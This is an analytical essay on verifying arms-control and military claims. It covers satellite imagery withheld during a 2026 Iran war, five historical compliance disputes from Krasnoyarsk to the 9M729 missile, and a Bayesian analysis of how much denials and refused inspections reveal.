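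Around the beginning of July, Planet reopened access to its images of Iran. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* puts the release at about 250,000 images. According to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the BBC's reporting, images of most of the rest of the region, including Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza, stayed closed. Anyone could now study the damage American and Israeli bombs had done to Iran, but many of the places that Iran and Israel had attacked remained hard to see.

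### Damage that Washington had not acknowledged

While Planet's pictures were unavailable, the BBC's verification team used other countries' satellites and older Planet pictures to assess the damage to American bases. Graphic Online's *Iran attacks damage 20 US military sites since start of war* reprints the team's finding that Iran had damaged 20 US military sites in eight countries, including bases American forces share with their hosts. The attacks seemed more extensive than American officials had publicly acknowledged. A US defence official declined to comment, citing "operational security reasons".

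The Post had reached a similar conclusion, counting 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 sites. It may have counted fewer sites than the BBC because its pictures ended on 14 April and it left out sites that American forces do not operate.

A US military spokesperson disputed that the damage was extensive or evidence of failure, and said that such assessments can mislead. The spokesperson gave no specifics, though they could have named any building that the Post had wrongly counted. The caution has some basis. Cancian pointed out that American forces sometimes let a missile hit an unimportant building to save an expensive interceptor, and may have made empty bases look occupied. The number of damaged buildings therefore doesn't establish how badly the attacks hurt the American military.

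### The security argument and its critics

Commercial satellite pictures can help an army find targets. *Responding to OSINT*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that radar pictures from the Finnish company ICEYE helped Ukraine locate more than 7,000 Russian military sites and troop positions within months. Planet said it imposed its restrictions to keep enemies from using its pictures against allied soldiers and civilians. By late April, Iranian attacks on American facilities had killed seven service members and injured more than 400 people.

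MizarVision's pictures made the danger look more concrete. In the week before the war, the company published pictures of American forces with the aircraft and missile defences labelled by AI, including F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base. Iran later attacked several of the places shown, including al-Udeid air base in Qatar, but NDTV found no confirmed evidence that Iran had used the pictures to choose its targets, and these large bases were already well known.

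On 8 May the U.S. State Department sanctioned three Chinese companies. It accused MizarVision of publishing pictures of American military activity, The Earth Eye of providing pictures to Iran, and Chang Guang of photographing American and allied bases to meet Iranian requests. The last two accusations are more serious, but the announcement included no pictures or orders that outsiders could check. MizarVision may even have used American pictures. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* describes its material as public information and pictures sold from Western satellites, while NDTV also considers a Chinese satellite network a possible source.

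Withholding American satellite pictures protects fewer soldiers if Iran can get pictures from China. Columbia Journalism Review reports that there is no evidence that Iran used pictures from any American company, and that Iran bought a Chinese-built satellite in 2024. The pictures Iran published show that it had a good source. The restrictions can still be useful, because another provider could have given Iran more frequent coverage.

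Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepts a short delay but not an indefinite one. He argues that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" and suspects that the longer restriction had more to do with embarrassing discoveries. His point about timing is convincing for most aircraft, which will have moved after two weeks, but less so for aircraft that routinely park in the same place. The Post found that an American E-3 surveillance plane seemed to have been destroyed after repeatedly parking in the same unprotected spot, a pattern that older pictures could have revealed.

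Even a two-week delay makes it harder to check official claims. Benjamin Strick, an investigator who uses public sources, says independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike. On the first day of the war, a missile killed at least 150 people at a school in Minab, Iran. President Trump denied that the United States was responsible. News organisations used satellite pictures to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos to identify it as probably an American Tomahawk. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) notes that, according to numerous news organisations, a US military investigation later reached the same conclusion about who was responsible. With a two-week delay, the satellite pictures would have arrived much later.

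Both sides therefore want control over the same few days. A company could reduce the conflict by publishing a hash of each withheld picture as soon as the picture was taken. When the company released the picture two weeks later, anyone could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it in the meantime. Journalists would not get the evidence any sooner, and the company could still choose never to release it.

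### Requests instead of orders

Since 1992, American law has required every American satellite imaging company to hold a licence that allows the government to make it withhold pictures for national security. The government has never formally used this power, known as shutter control. A 2020 update says that restrictions must be for the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

By asking instead of ordering, officials avoided having to show that an indefinite restriction on most of the Middle East met that standard. Planet could in theory have refused, but the US government is its biggest customer. In May 2024 Ukraine also announced an agreement with unnamed companies to limit pictures of its own territory, because it feared Russia would use them.

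In November 2026, the New York Times published an opinion piece about the restrictions by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, which Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises. The restrictions had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, and Planet had by then restored only part of its coverage. Protecting American bases is a harder justification to sustain for withholding pictures of Gaza. Abdel-Ghani (2026) asserts a motive in the headline *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that the evidence doesn't establish. The restrictions did make American strikes harder to examine, but a government concerned only about its soldiers might have requested many of the same restrictions.

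The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubts that restricting American companies works, because Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places. If he is right, journalists may increasingly have to rely on Chinese images to check disputed pictures of American bases.

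Common Space, a nonprofit, wants to launch a satellite for journalists and aid organisations from a country outside American control, but it has not yet found the country or the funding. Its aim overlaps with proposals for an international satellite agency.

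## Five disputed accusations and what became of them

Genuine satellite pictures have led governments to make both true and false accusations. The Soviet Union did build a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk, and Syria was building a secret nuclear reactor. But a suspected nuclear site at Kumchang-ri, in North Korea, turned out to be empty tunnels, and Iraq did not have the stocks of chemical and biological weapons that the United States accused it of hiding in 2003. The United States and Russia never agreed on the range of Russia's 9M729 missile, though later evidence favours the American account.

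### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was a phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically from a fixed antenna, so a picture of the antenna shows which way the radar faces. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), the site was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory.

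The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards. A radar there can warn of an attack but is badly placed to guide defensive missiles over the interior. The United States said the Krasnoyarsk radar broke this rule and that its position suited it to running a missile defence.

Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. A statement agreed alongside the treaty exempted large radars built for that purpose, so this would have been a strong defence if true. But the radar's design made it hard to believe. Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned blog, describes the radar as essentially identical to others that the Soviet Union acknowledged were for detecting missiles.

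In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took members of the US Congress, an American scientist and some journalists to see the radar. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that they took over 1,000 photographs and that nobody tried to interfere. The visit did not end the dispute. The radar was unfinished, so the visitors could not watch it track anything, and the satellites had already shown where it stood and which way it faced.

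By then, officials on both sides had privately reached much the same conclusion. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inwards. The National Security Archive has published his note. A CIA report from June 1986, which remained secret until 2000, had concluded that the radar was meant to close a gap in the early-warning network, and that the Soviets had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. That was still a violation, but much less alarming than a radar for running a missile defence.

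The two governments argued about what the Soviet Union should get for giving up the radar. In October 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev offered to stop construction for a year, and Secretary of State George Shultz replied that the radar had to be dismantled. A month later, in the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, senior Soviet officials recommended pressing for American concessions in return and complained about a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland. In August 1988 the United States threatened to declare a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to leave the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Soviet officials also suggested turning the radar into a space centre, and one informally proposed that the two countries run it together.

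On 23 October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman calls this dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the officials' paper two years earlier.

The admission came six years after satellites found the radar. Shevardnadze compared the building in size to an Egyptian pyramid, yet it had taken the satellites some time to find it. Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, says the radar went undetected for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look there. The Los Angeles Times dates the start of construction to about 1979, which would make the delay closer to four years.

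### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* dates American suspicion of Kumchang-ri to 1989, when satellite photographs showed workers building tunnels and pipelines there. The military construction crew had also built North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. The amount of excavated earth suggested a space large enough for a reactor or a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. The site's dams and pipeline could have been part of a cooling system.

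In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American intelligence analysts believed North Korea was planning a secret reactor and reprocessing centre under a mountain. This would have broken the 1994 Agreed Framework, under which the North had frozen its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. In October a South Korean opposition politician claimed that the site and another nearby would soon produce enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

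North Korea first said that the tunnels were for storing food, and later that they were for national security but had nothing to do with nuclear work. Kenneth Quinones, a former US diplomat who had made 13 trips to the country, thought an innocent explanation plausible. In *North Korea's Underground Construction* (1998), he pointed out that North Korea put many factories and most military installations underground because it remembered American bombing in the Korean War. He had also flown over the reported area in a helicopter and noticed nothing unusual. But the newspaper had placed the site northeast of Yongbyon, and the tunnels that Americans later visited were to the northwest, so he probably flew over the wrong mountains. His general point about tunnels was still right, and he recommended a visit to find out what these ones were for.

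North Korea asked for $300 million to allow an inspection. The United States refused to pay for access, but in March 1999 it agreed to start a project to improve potato growing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. American officials insisted that food aid was separate. NTI notes that North Korea received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, after the inspection. The match with the original demand is suspicious, but the United States had already pledged 500,000 tons in 1998, before any agreement on a visit.

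Fourteen Americans went to North Korea in May 1999 and spent three days at the site. According to the official account, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they chose where to go and measured and videotaped all the underground areas of the main complex. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment.

*Kumchangni*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the American conclusions in more detail. The site contained neither a plutonium reactor nor a reprocessing plant, finished or unfinished. It was unsuitable for a reactor of the Yongbyon type and badly designed for a reprocessing plant, though major changes could have made it usable for one. The same page puts the excavation at 400,000 cubic metres, enough to hold a reactor of about 200 megawatts, but the volume alone could not show whether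 the space was one big hall or a long series of tunnels.

Sceptics said that North Korea might have moved equipment out first, since satellites had seen more vehicles and people there before the visit. State Department spokesman James Rubin answered that construction had not reached the stage where anyone would expect equipment, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports. This is a good answer because turning a finished reactor hall back into a rough tunnel is much harder than removing equipment. A second American team found the site unchanged in May 2000, according to the U.S. State Department's *Text* (2000).

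The American verdict came ten months after the newspaper report. Nobody outside North Korea has established what the tunnels were for, although NTI mentions a defector's claim that they ventilated a uranium plant about 30 kilometres away. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, so the empty site did not mean that it had given up nuclear weapons.

### Iraq's missing weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. UN inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return until 27 November 2002. In the meantime, American analysts relied largely on satellites, intercepted communications and defectors. In October 2002 a US intelligence estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

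On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Security Council satellite pictures of a munitions depot at Taji, near Baghdad. He said four of its bunkers held chemical munitions. His evidence included a truck parked beside a bunker, which he identified as a decontamination vehicle in case of a leak. A later picture showed the truck gone and UN inspectors arriving, and Powell said Iraq had cleaned up the bunkers before they came.

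In December, Iraq had said in a declaration of about 12,000 pages that it had no banned weapons left. Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors, also doubted Powell's interpretation. He told the Council that the two pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could just as easily have been routine. He added that Iraq had declared the depot and would have expected inspectors to visit it.

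Blix's inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before the war. They found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. They did find a smaller violation, the Al Samoud 2 missile, which could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and they supervised the destruction of about 70 of the missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which investigated the nuclear claims, found no evidence that Iraq wanted its high-strength aluminium tubes for anything but rockets, although the United States had said they were for enriching uranium. It also found that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were forged.

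American officials did not accept that empty sites cleared Iraq, and the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, then searched the country, read captured documents and questioned Iraqi scientists and officials. In its final report in October 2004, two years after the intelligence estimate, it said that Iraq had no stockpiles and had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to restart some programmes once sanctions ended. Iraq had destroyed its weapons secretly and kept poor records, so it had been unable to prove its account, which was largely true.

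A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb examined the American errors in 2005. Analysts had relied heavily on a type of tanker truck as a sign of chemical weapons. They had also seen activity increase at suspect sites, but American satellites had been photographing those sites more often. If trucks visit a depot on one day in ten, pictures from ten different days will show them about once, and pictures from 50 days about five times. An analyst who counts sightings without dividing by the number of pictures will wrongly conclude that activity has increased.

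### The building at Dair Alzour

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a large building in the Syrian desert near Dair Alzour, at a place also called Al Kibar. The Israeli government kept silent, but Israeli and American officials soon leaked the reason. They said North Korea had helped Syria build a reactor for making plutonium, modelled on the one at Yongbyon. That October the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published satellite pictures of the site and cautiously supported the claim, according to NTI.

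In April 2008 American officials made the accusation openly and released photographs taken inside the building during construction, which were stronger evidence than any satellite picture of its roof. They said they had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had not found the other facilities such a programme would need.

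Syria said the site was a conventional military base. It removed the wreckage and put up a new building. In June 2008 it let IAEA inspectors visit, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria suggested these came from Israeli munitions, which the IAEA thought unlikely. Syria then refused follow-up visits. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Its Board of Governors declared Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council.

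The investigation made little progress for more than a decade. In 2024 the IAEA took samples at three locations thought to be connected with the site. At one of them it found many chemically processed natural uranium particles. According to the Arms Control Association (2025), some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making reactor fuel. Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, and in June 2025 his successor, Ahmad al-Sharaa, granted the agency unrestricted access.

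On 17 July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about a site that Syria had never declared. Inspectors went there in August and found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said they had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). At Dair Alzour itself, excavation uncovered cooling infrastructure "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor".

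According to Murphy (2026), *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, 55 of the 73 tonnes were in fuel rods, and the fuel had been made in Syria. The Yongbyon reactor holds roughly 50 tonnes, so the rods amount to about one full load for a reactor of the same design. In its report of 1 September, the agency established that the old government should have declared the reactor, the fuel plant and the store. On 9 September the Board of Governors agreed by consensus that Syria was no longer in breach.

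News articles differ on how certain the agency now is. Murphy's first article says the agency's report confirmed that the building was a reactor, while Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, says it confirmed that this was "very likely". After the discovery of the fuel, "very likely" seems too cautious, because a conventional military base has no use for 55 tonnes of uranium fuel rods.

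The new government had reasons besides openness to cooperate, since it wants to repair Syria's international standing and can blame everything on its predecessor. These motives would seriously weaken the case if it rested on the government's word, but inspectors have examined the metal themselves.

The finding came almost 19 years after the bombing. Grossi said that the reactor was "almost completed" and of a type very efficient at producing weapons material, but that "intentions cannot be judged". The Institute for Science and International Security says that the report does not explain North Korea's role or how Syria planned to extract plutonium (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). Grossi said that nobody had so far asked him to investigate the North Korean connection further.

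Israel may have known about the hidden uranium before the IAEA did. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Israeli officials say they had been watching a store called "Site 99" for two years. An American official says the material there included yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore. If this was the site that inspectors later visited, the tip was right about the place but left out the most important fact, that most of the uranium was already in fuel rods.

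### The range of the 9M729

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in late 2017 it identified the missile as the 9M729.

In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said that Russia had fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile that could fly a banned distance.

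The argument is sound if Russia used the same missile in both sets of tests. Outsiders could not check that because the United States published no flight data. It said it had given Russia enough detail to identify the missile, and its NATO allies backed the accusation in December 2018.

Russia first said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. After they named it, Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but denied that it could fly a banned distance. On 23 January 2019 the defence ministry invited foreign military attachés and journalists to an exhibition hall near Moscow and showed them the missile's launch canister, a launcher and a diagram. General Mikhail Matveevsky said the 9M729 was a modernised version of an older, legal missile, the 9M728, with a heavier warhead that cut its maximum range from 490 to 480 kilometres.

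The United States and its main allies did not attend. American officials had already said that Russia would control the conditions of such a display, and that a display could not show the missile's range.

They were right about the range, because how far a cruise missile can fly depends mostly on how much fuel it carries and how fast it burns that fuel, and neither is visible on a closed canister. A hypothetical missile that burns a quarter of a kilogram of fuel per kilometre would need 120 kilograms to fly 480 kilometres and 500 kilograms to fly 2,000. In a body half a metre wide, the smaller load would fill a tank about 0.8 metres long and the larger one about 3.2 metres.

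If Russia had opened the missile and let American engineers measure its fuel tank, the engineers could have calculated its range. They would still have needed to confirm that it matched the deployed missiles, perhaps by choosing it themselves from a deployed battalion. Even then, the dispute over the old tests would have remained, because the treaty also banned testing a missile with a prohibited range. A short demonstration flight would not have helped. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as how far it could fly before running out of fuel, and a missile that stopped after 480 kilometres might have been programmed to land early.

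The United States probably lost little technical information by staying away. But attending would have had few drawbacks, and US experts could have asked for the missing measurements in front of witnesses. Washington wanted Russia to destroy the missiles, which Russia refused to do.

Russia made accusations too, including that the American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, which the treaty would have banned on land. The United States replied that the launchers lacked the equipment and software to do so. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and sixteen days later the United States fired a cruise missile from the ground using the same type of launcher, the Mk 41. The test showed that the basic launcher could do what Russia said, but not that the ones in Romania were ready to.

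The strongest public evidence about the 9M729 emerged after the treaty ended. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia had been firing the missile at Ukraine. A Ukrainian source said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, and Reuters saw pictures of debris marked 9M729 from a village near Lviv, about 600 kilometres from the Russian border. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in the accusation being believed, and the markings do not show where the missile was launched. But if the debris is genuine and the missile was launched from Russian territory, it flew further than the 480 kilometres that Matveevsky called its maximum. Russia has still not conceded that the missile can exceed that range, 12 years after the first public accusation.

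### What settled each dispute

| Dispute | Accusation | First visit or display | Answer | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | 1983 | September 1987 | October 1989 | Soviet admission, supported by internal documents |
| Kumchang-ri | August 1998 | May 1999 | June 1999 | Three days of inspection at the site |
| Iraq | Autumn 2002 | November 2002 | October 2004 | Searches, documents and interviews after an invasion |
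| Dair Alzour | Autumn 2007 | June 2008 | September 2026 | Uranium fuel and excavation after a change of government |
| 9M729 | July 2014 | January 2019 | None agreed | Missile debris now supports the accusation |

Satellite pictures alone did not settle any of these disputes. They came closest at Krasnoyarsk, because the treaty restricted where a radar could stand and which way it could face, and both were visible from space. Only the Soviet claim about the radar's purpose had to be checked against other evidence. The 9M729 dispute depended on how far the missile could fly, which no photograph of a parked launcher could show.

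Visits worked best where the suspected object was too large to remove without leaving traces and the visitors chose their own route, as at Kumchang-ri. Rubin could point to bare rock there to answer the suspicion that North Korea had emptied the site. Inspectors in Iraq also had wide access, but the accusation was about shells and containers that trucks could carry away. Washington could therefore say that Iraq had emptied every bunker they found empty, and Blix had no evidence as convincing as the bare rock to answer this.

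The two clearest confirmations depended on political change. Gorbachev's government gave up a radar that its predecessors had started, and Syria's new rulers exposed a programme that Assad had hidden. Such admissions are strong evidence when they embarrass the people making them. They are weaker when the blame falls on somebody else, and then physical evidence such as the Syrian fuel rods matters more. Katayev's 1986 note is especially convincing because he wrote it for his superiors, not for a foreign audience.

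An accusation can also be right about the violation and wrong about the details. At Krasnoyarsk, American officials correctly identified a forbidden radar but publicly stressed a use that CIA analysts did not think was its purpose. A government's admission of a violation does not confirm everything its accuser said about it.

The accusers were right about Krasnoyarsk and Dair Alzour, probably right about the 9M729, and largely wrong about Kumchang-ri and Iraq. This three-in-five rate can't be generalized to other accusations because these cases are famous, and disputes become famous partly because they were eventually resolved or led to war.

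Whether a dispute gets resolved also depends on whether the accused state is guilty. Suppose that governments make 100 accusations, of which 70 are true. Most of the innocent states allow visits, which disprove 20 of the 30 false accusations. Most of the guilty states refuse, and only ten of the 70 true accusations are proved. In 20 of the 30 resolved cases, then, the accuser was wrong. A reader who judged by those cases alone would think that two-thirds of accusations were false, when only 30% were.

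The record can also make officials look more reliable than they are, if they quietly drop their mistaken accusations and publicise the ones they can prove. Many accusations never leave classified channels, and nobody can count the violations that satellites missed.

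## How much a denial or a refused inspection tells an observer

Accused governments deny almost every charge, and many also refuse inspections. A denial or refusal is evidence only if guilty and innocent governments tend to respond differently. An observer who can roughly estimate that difference can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

### Pictures, denials and refusals

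The rule is easiest to use with odds. If an accusation has a probability p of being true, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The observer multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In a hypothetical example, an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a country is hiding missile launchers. A satellite picture then appears that is six times as likely if the country is hiding launchers as if it is not. This raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.5, a probability of 60%. The country denies the accusation. A guilty government would be just as likely to issue that denial as an innocent one, so the denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 60%.

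Next, the country refuses to let inspectors in. If 90% of guilty governments and 60% of innocent ones would refuse, the ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the probability rises to 69%. If only 10% of innocent governments would refuse, the ratio is 9 and the probability rises to 93%. The two results differ only because of how often innocent governments are assumed to refuse, which the observer usually has to guess.

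If a refusal makes guilt more likely, agreeing to a visit has to make it less likely. With the first set of figures, 10% of guilty governments and 40% of innocent ones would agree, so agreement lowers the probability of guilt from 60% to 27% before inspectors have seen anything. An observer who treats a refusal as a sign of guilt therefore can't also treat an invitation as a sign that the host has already emptied the site.

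The starting probability also makes a large difference:

| Starting probability | After the picture | After a refusal, if 60% of innocent governments refuse | After a refusal, if 10% of them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 32% | 74% |
| 20% | 60% | 69% | 93% |
| 50% | 86% | 90% | 98% |

Two observers can therefore agree about the picture and the refusal and still reach 32% and 90%. Observers have no agreed way to choose the starting figure. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the mathematics of inspections, notes that inspected parties obey the rules in the vast majority of cases. That supports a low starting figure for a routine inspection, but a publicly accused government is not a routine case.

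### Why an innocent government refuses

An inspector who checks a base for forbidden weapons also sees its guards, its layout and its other weapons. Inspectors have to see enough to reassure the other side, but not so much that it gains an advantage in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

Their model has two states, one of which can try to arm in secret. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and a success becomes known at once. If the attempt fails, the other state still detects it with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are present. Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, a deal deters secret arming if

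[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λB − k

S is the total the two states save by avoiding a war or an arms race, so it is the most the deal can offer as a reward for compliance. B is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than after being caught and punished. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

If k is 1, λ is 0.2, B is 20 and S is 6, the right side is 3, so the bracket must be at least 0.5 and τ at least 0.375. If satellites alone provide a τ of 0.2, the deal needs inspectors. But the more the inspectors see, the more tempted their government will be to use what they have learned in an attack. If that temptation becomes too strong once τ passes 0.6, any τ between 0.375 and 0.6 will work. If it becomes too strong at 0.3, no τ will work, even though both states would have been better off with a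 deal.

Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing Iraq's weapons programmes and protecting Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. Inspectors thorough enough to clear Iraq would have learned much about how to reach him, at a time when the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, though some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq could be resisting to protect Saddam.

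Iraq also gives a rough idea of the likelihood ratio for one government. It hid parts of its programmes for years after the Gulf War, and it kept resisting intrusive visits after it had suspended those programmes, which Coe and Vaynman say happened by 1996 at the latest. If a government resists inspectors whether or not it has something to hide, its resistance is very weak evidence that it is hiding something.

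Coe and Vaynman go further and say the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. This is doubtful, because inspectors had wide access to Iraq from November 2002 and the United States still invaded less than four months later. Coe and Vaynman argue that a permanent and much denser inspection system would have satisfied Washington, but nobody tried one.

A government may even refuse inspection because it has too few weapons. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help protect France against Germany, and British ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little the promise was worth.

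In the early 1980s, during the talks that led to the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections at almost any missile site at any time. American officials later decided that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves because Soviet inspectors would see too much in the United States. They instead proposed inspecting a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides found this kind of inspection safe enough to accept.

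A narrower inspection also makes a refusal more informative. Many innocent governments would refuse inspectors who could go anywhere, but few would have a good reason to reject a sensor that measures only one thing. In the invented example, narrowing the inspection raises the figure from 69% to 93%. An accuser who wants a refusal to count against the accused should therefore propose the least intrusive inspection that could settle the matter. The host also has to believe the inspection is safe, and after the CIA's activities in Iraq, a promise of confidentiality may not be enough.

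The trade-off is likely to be severe for AI data centers. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be worst where a forbidden activity looks like a civilian one and where unrelated secrets are kept nearby. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. AI chips are a particularly clear case. An inspector might have to examine customers' data or the AI models themselves to find out what the chips are computing, and an innocent owner could reasonably object. Counting the chips would reveal much less, so refusing a count would be more suspicious.

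It also matters who refuses. When the Chinese government blocked all American end-use checks before October 2022, its refusals were not evidence that any particular company had diverted anything. A refusal that singled out one company would be stronger evidence.

### Are refusals better evidence than inspections?

Morić and Korda write that on-site inspections rarely uncover direct treaty violations, and that a party's refusal to cooperate or provide clarification is a better indicator. They give no figures for either claim. Inspections may also find few violations because they deter them, since governments that expect inspectors follow the rules at the sites inspectors might visit.

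Suppose an observer puts the probability of a violation at 60%, and inspectors would find a violation 30% of the time if there were one and never report one that isn't there. Finding one would raise the probability to 100%, which no refusal can match, but that will happen in only 18% of visits (0.6 × 0.3). If they find nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 and the probability falls to 51%. A refusal that 60% of innocent governments would also have made raises it to 69%. So a clean visit and an ordinary refusal each change the probability by nine points, in opposite directions. Morić and Korda's claim holds up better for a refusal that few innocent governments would make, which raises the probability to 93%.

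The best-known disputes only weakly support the claim that a state that refuses inspection is hiding a violation. Syria fits the claim, since it refused follow-up visits and had built a reactor. But Iraq resisted inspectors for years without having the weapons stocks that the United States accused it of hiding, and North Korea demanded $300 million for a visit to empty tunnels. The Soviet Union let American visitors photograph its illegal radar, and Russia displayed the canister of a probably illegal missile. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, but an observer who relied on refusals alone would have misjudged most of them.

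More recently, Russia refused inspections under New START. The refusal was itself a breach of the treaty, but it was a poor guide to the number of Russian launchers, since the United States still found no large-scale activity above the limits.

The part of the claim about clarification is more convincing. An innocent government reveals much less by answering a narrow question than by opening a missile base, so it has less reason to refuse. Russia's refusal in December 2024 to discuss American concerns about its warhead numbers was probably better evidence against it than its refusal to admit inspectors. Even so, a government at war may refuse to discuss anything with its enemy's main arms supplier.

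### Denials that outsiders can check

Guilty and innocent governments both issue bare denials because doing so carries little risk. A detailed denial is riskier for a guilty government because somebody may check the details.

In the invented dispute over whether an object is a missile canister or a water pipe, the accused government now adds that a named factory delivered the pipe on 3 May to an irrigation project 40 kilometres away, where it is in use. Suppose that 60% of innocent governments would give such details and 30% of guilty ones would. A guilty government is then half as likely to give them (a ratio of 0.5), so the statement by itself lowers a 60% probability of guilt to 43%.

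Reporters then check the delivery records and look for the pipe in satellite pictures. If a true story passes this check 95% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, a pass lowers the probability to about 14%. A failure is 16 times as likely if the story is false (0.8/0.05), so it raises the probability to 92%. The details make the denial much more useful to outsiders whether the story passes or fails.

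Russia's statement about the 9M729 missile was checkable because it gave a specific maximum range, which debris found in Ukraine could later contradict. The Emirati reply about Chinese howitzers in Sudan was harder to check because it named no other buyer.

A government that changes its story is not necessarily guilty. North Korea gave two different explanations for its tunnels, but inspectors found no nuclear equipment in them. Innocent governments keep military secrets too, and the official who issues the first denial may not know what the site is for.

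### What the accuser's word is worth

The same rule applies to a government's accusation. Suppose a hostile neighbour would accuse a country 95% of the time if it were guilty and 80% of the time if it were innocent. The ratio of those rates is about 1.2, so the accusation raises a 20% probability of guilt only to 23%. A more careful government might accuse the country 60% of the time if it were guilty and 5% of the time if it were innocent. That ratio is 12, so its accusation would raise the same 20% to 75%.

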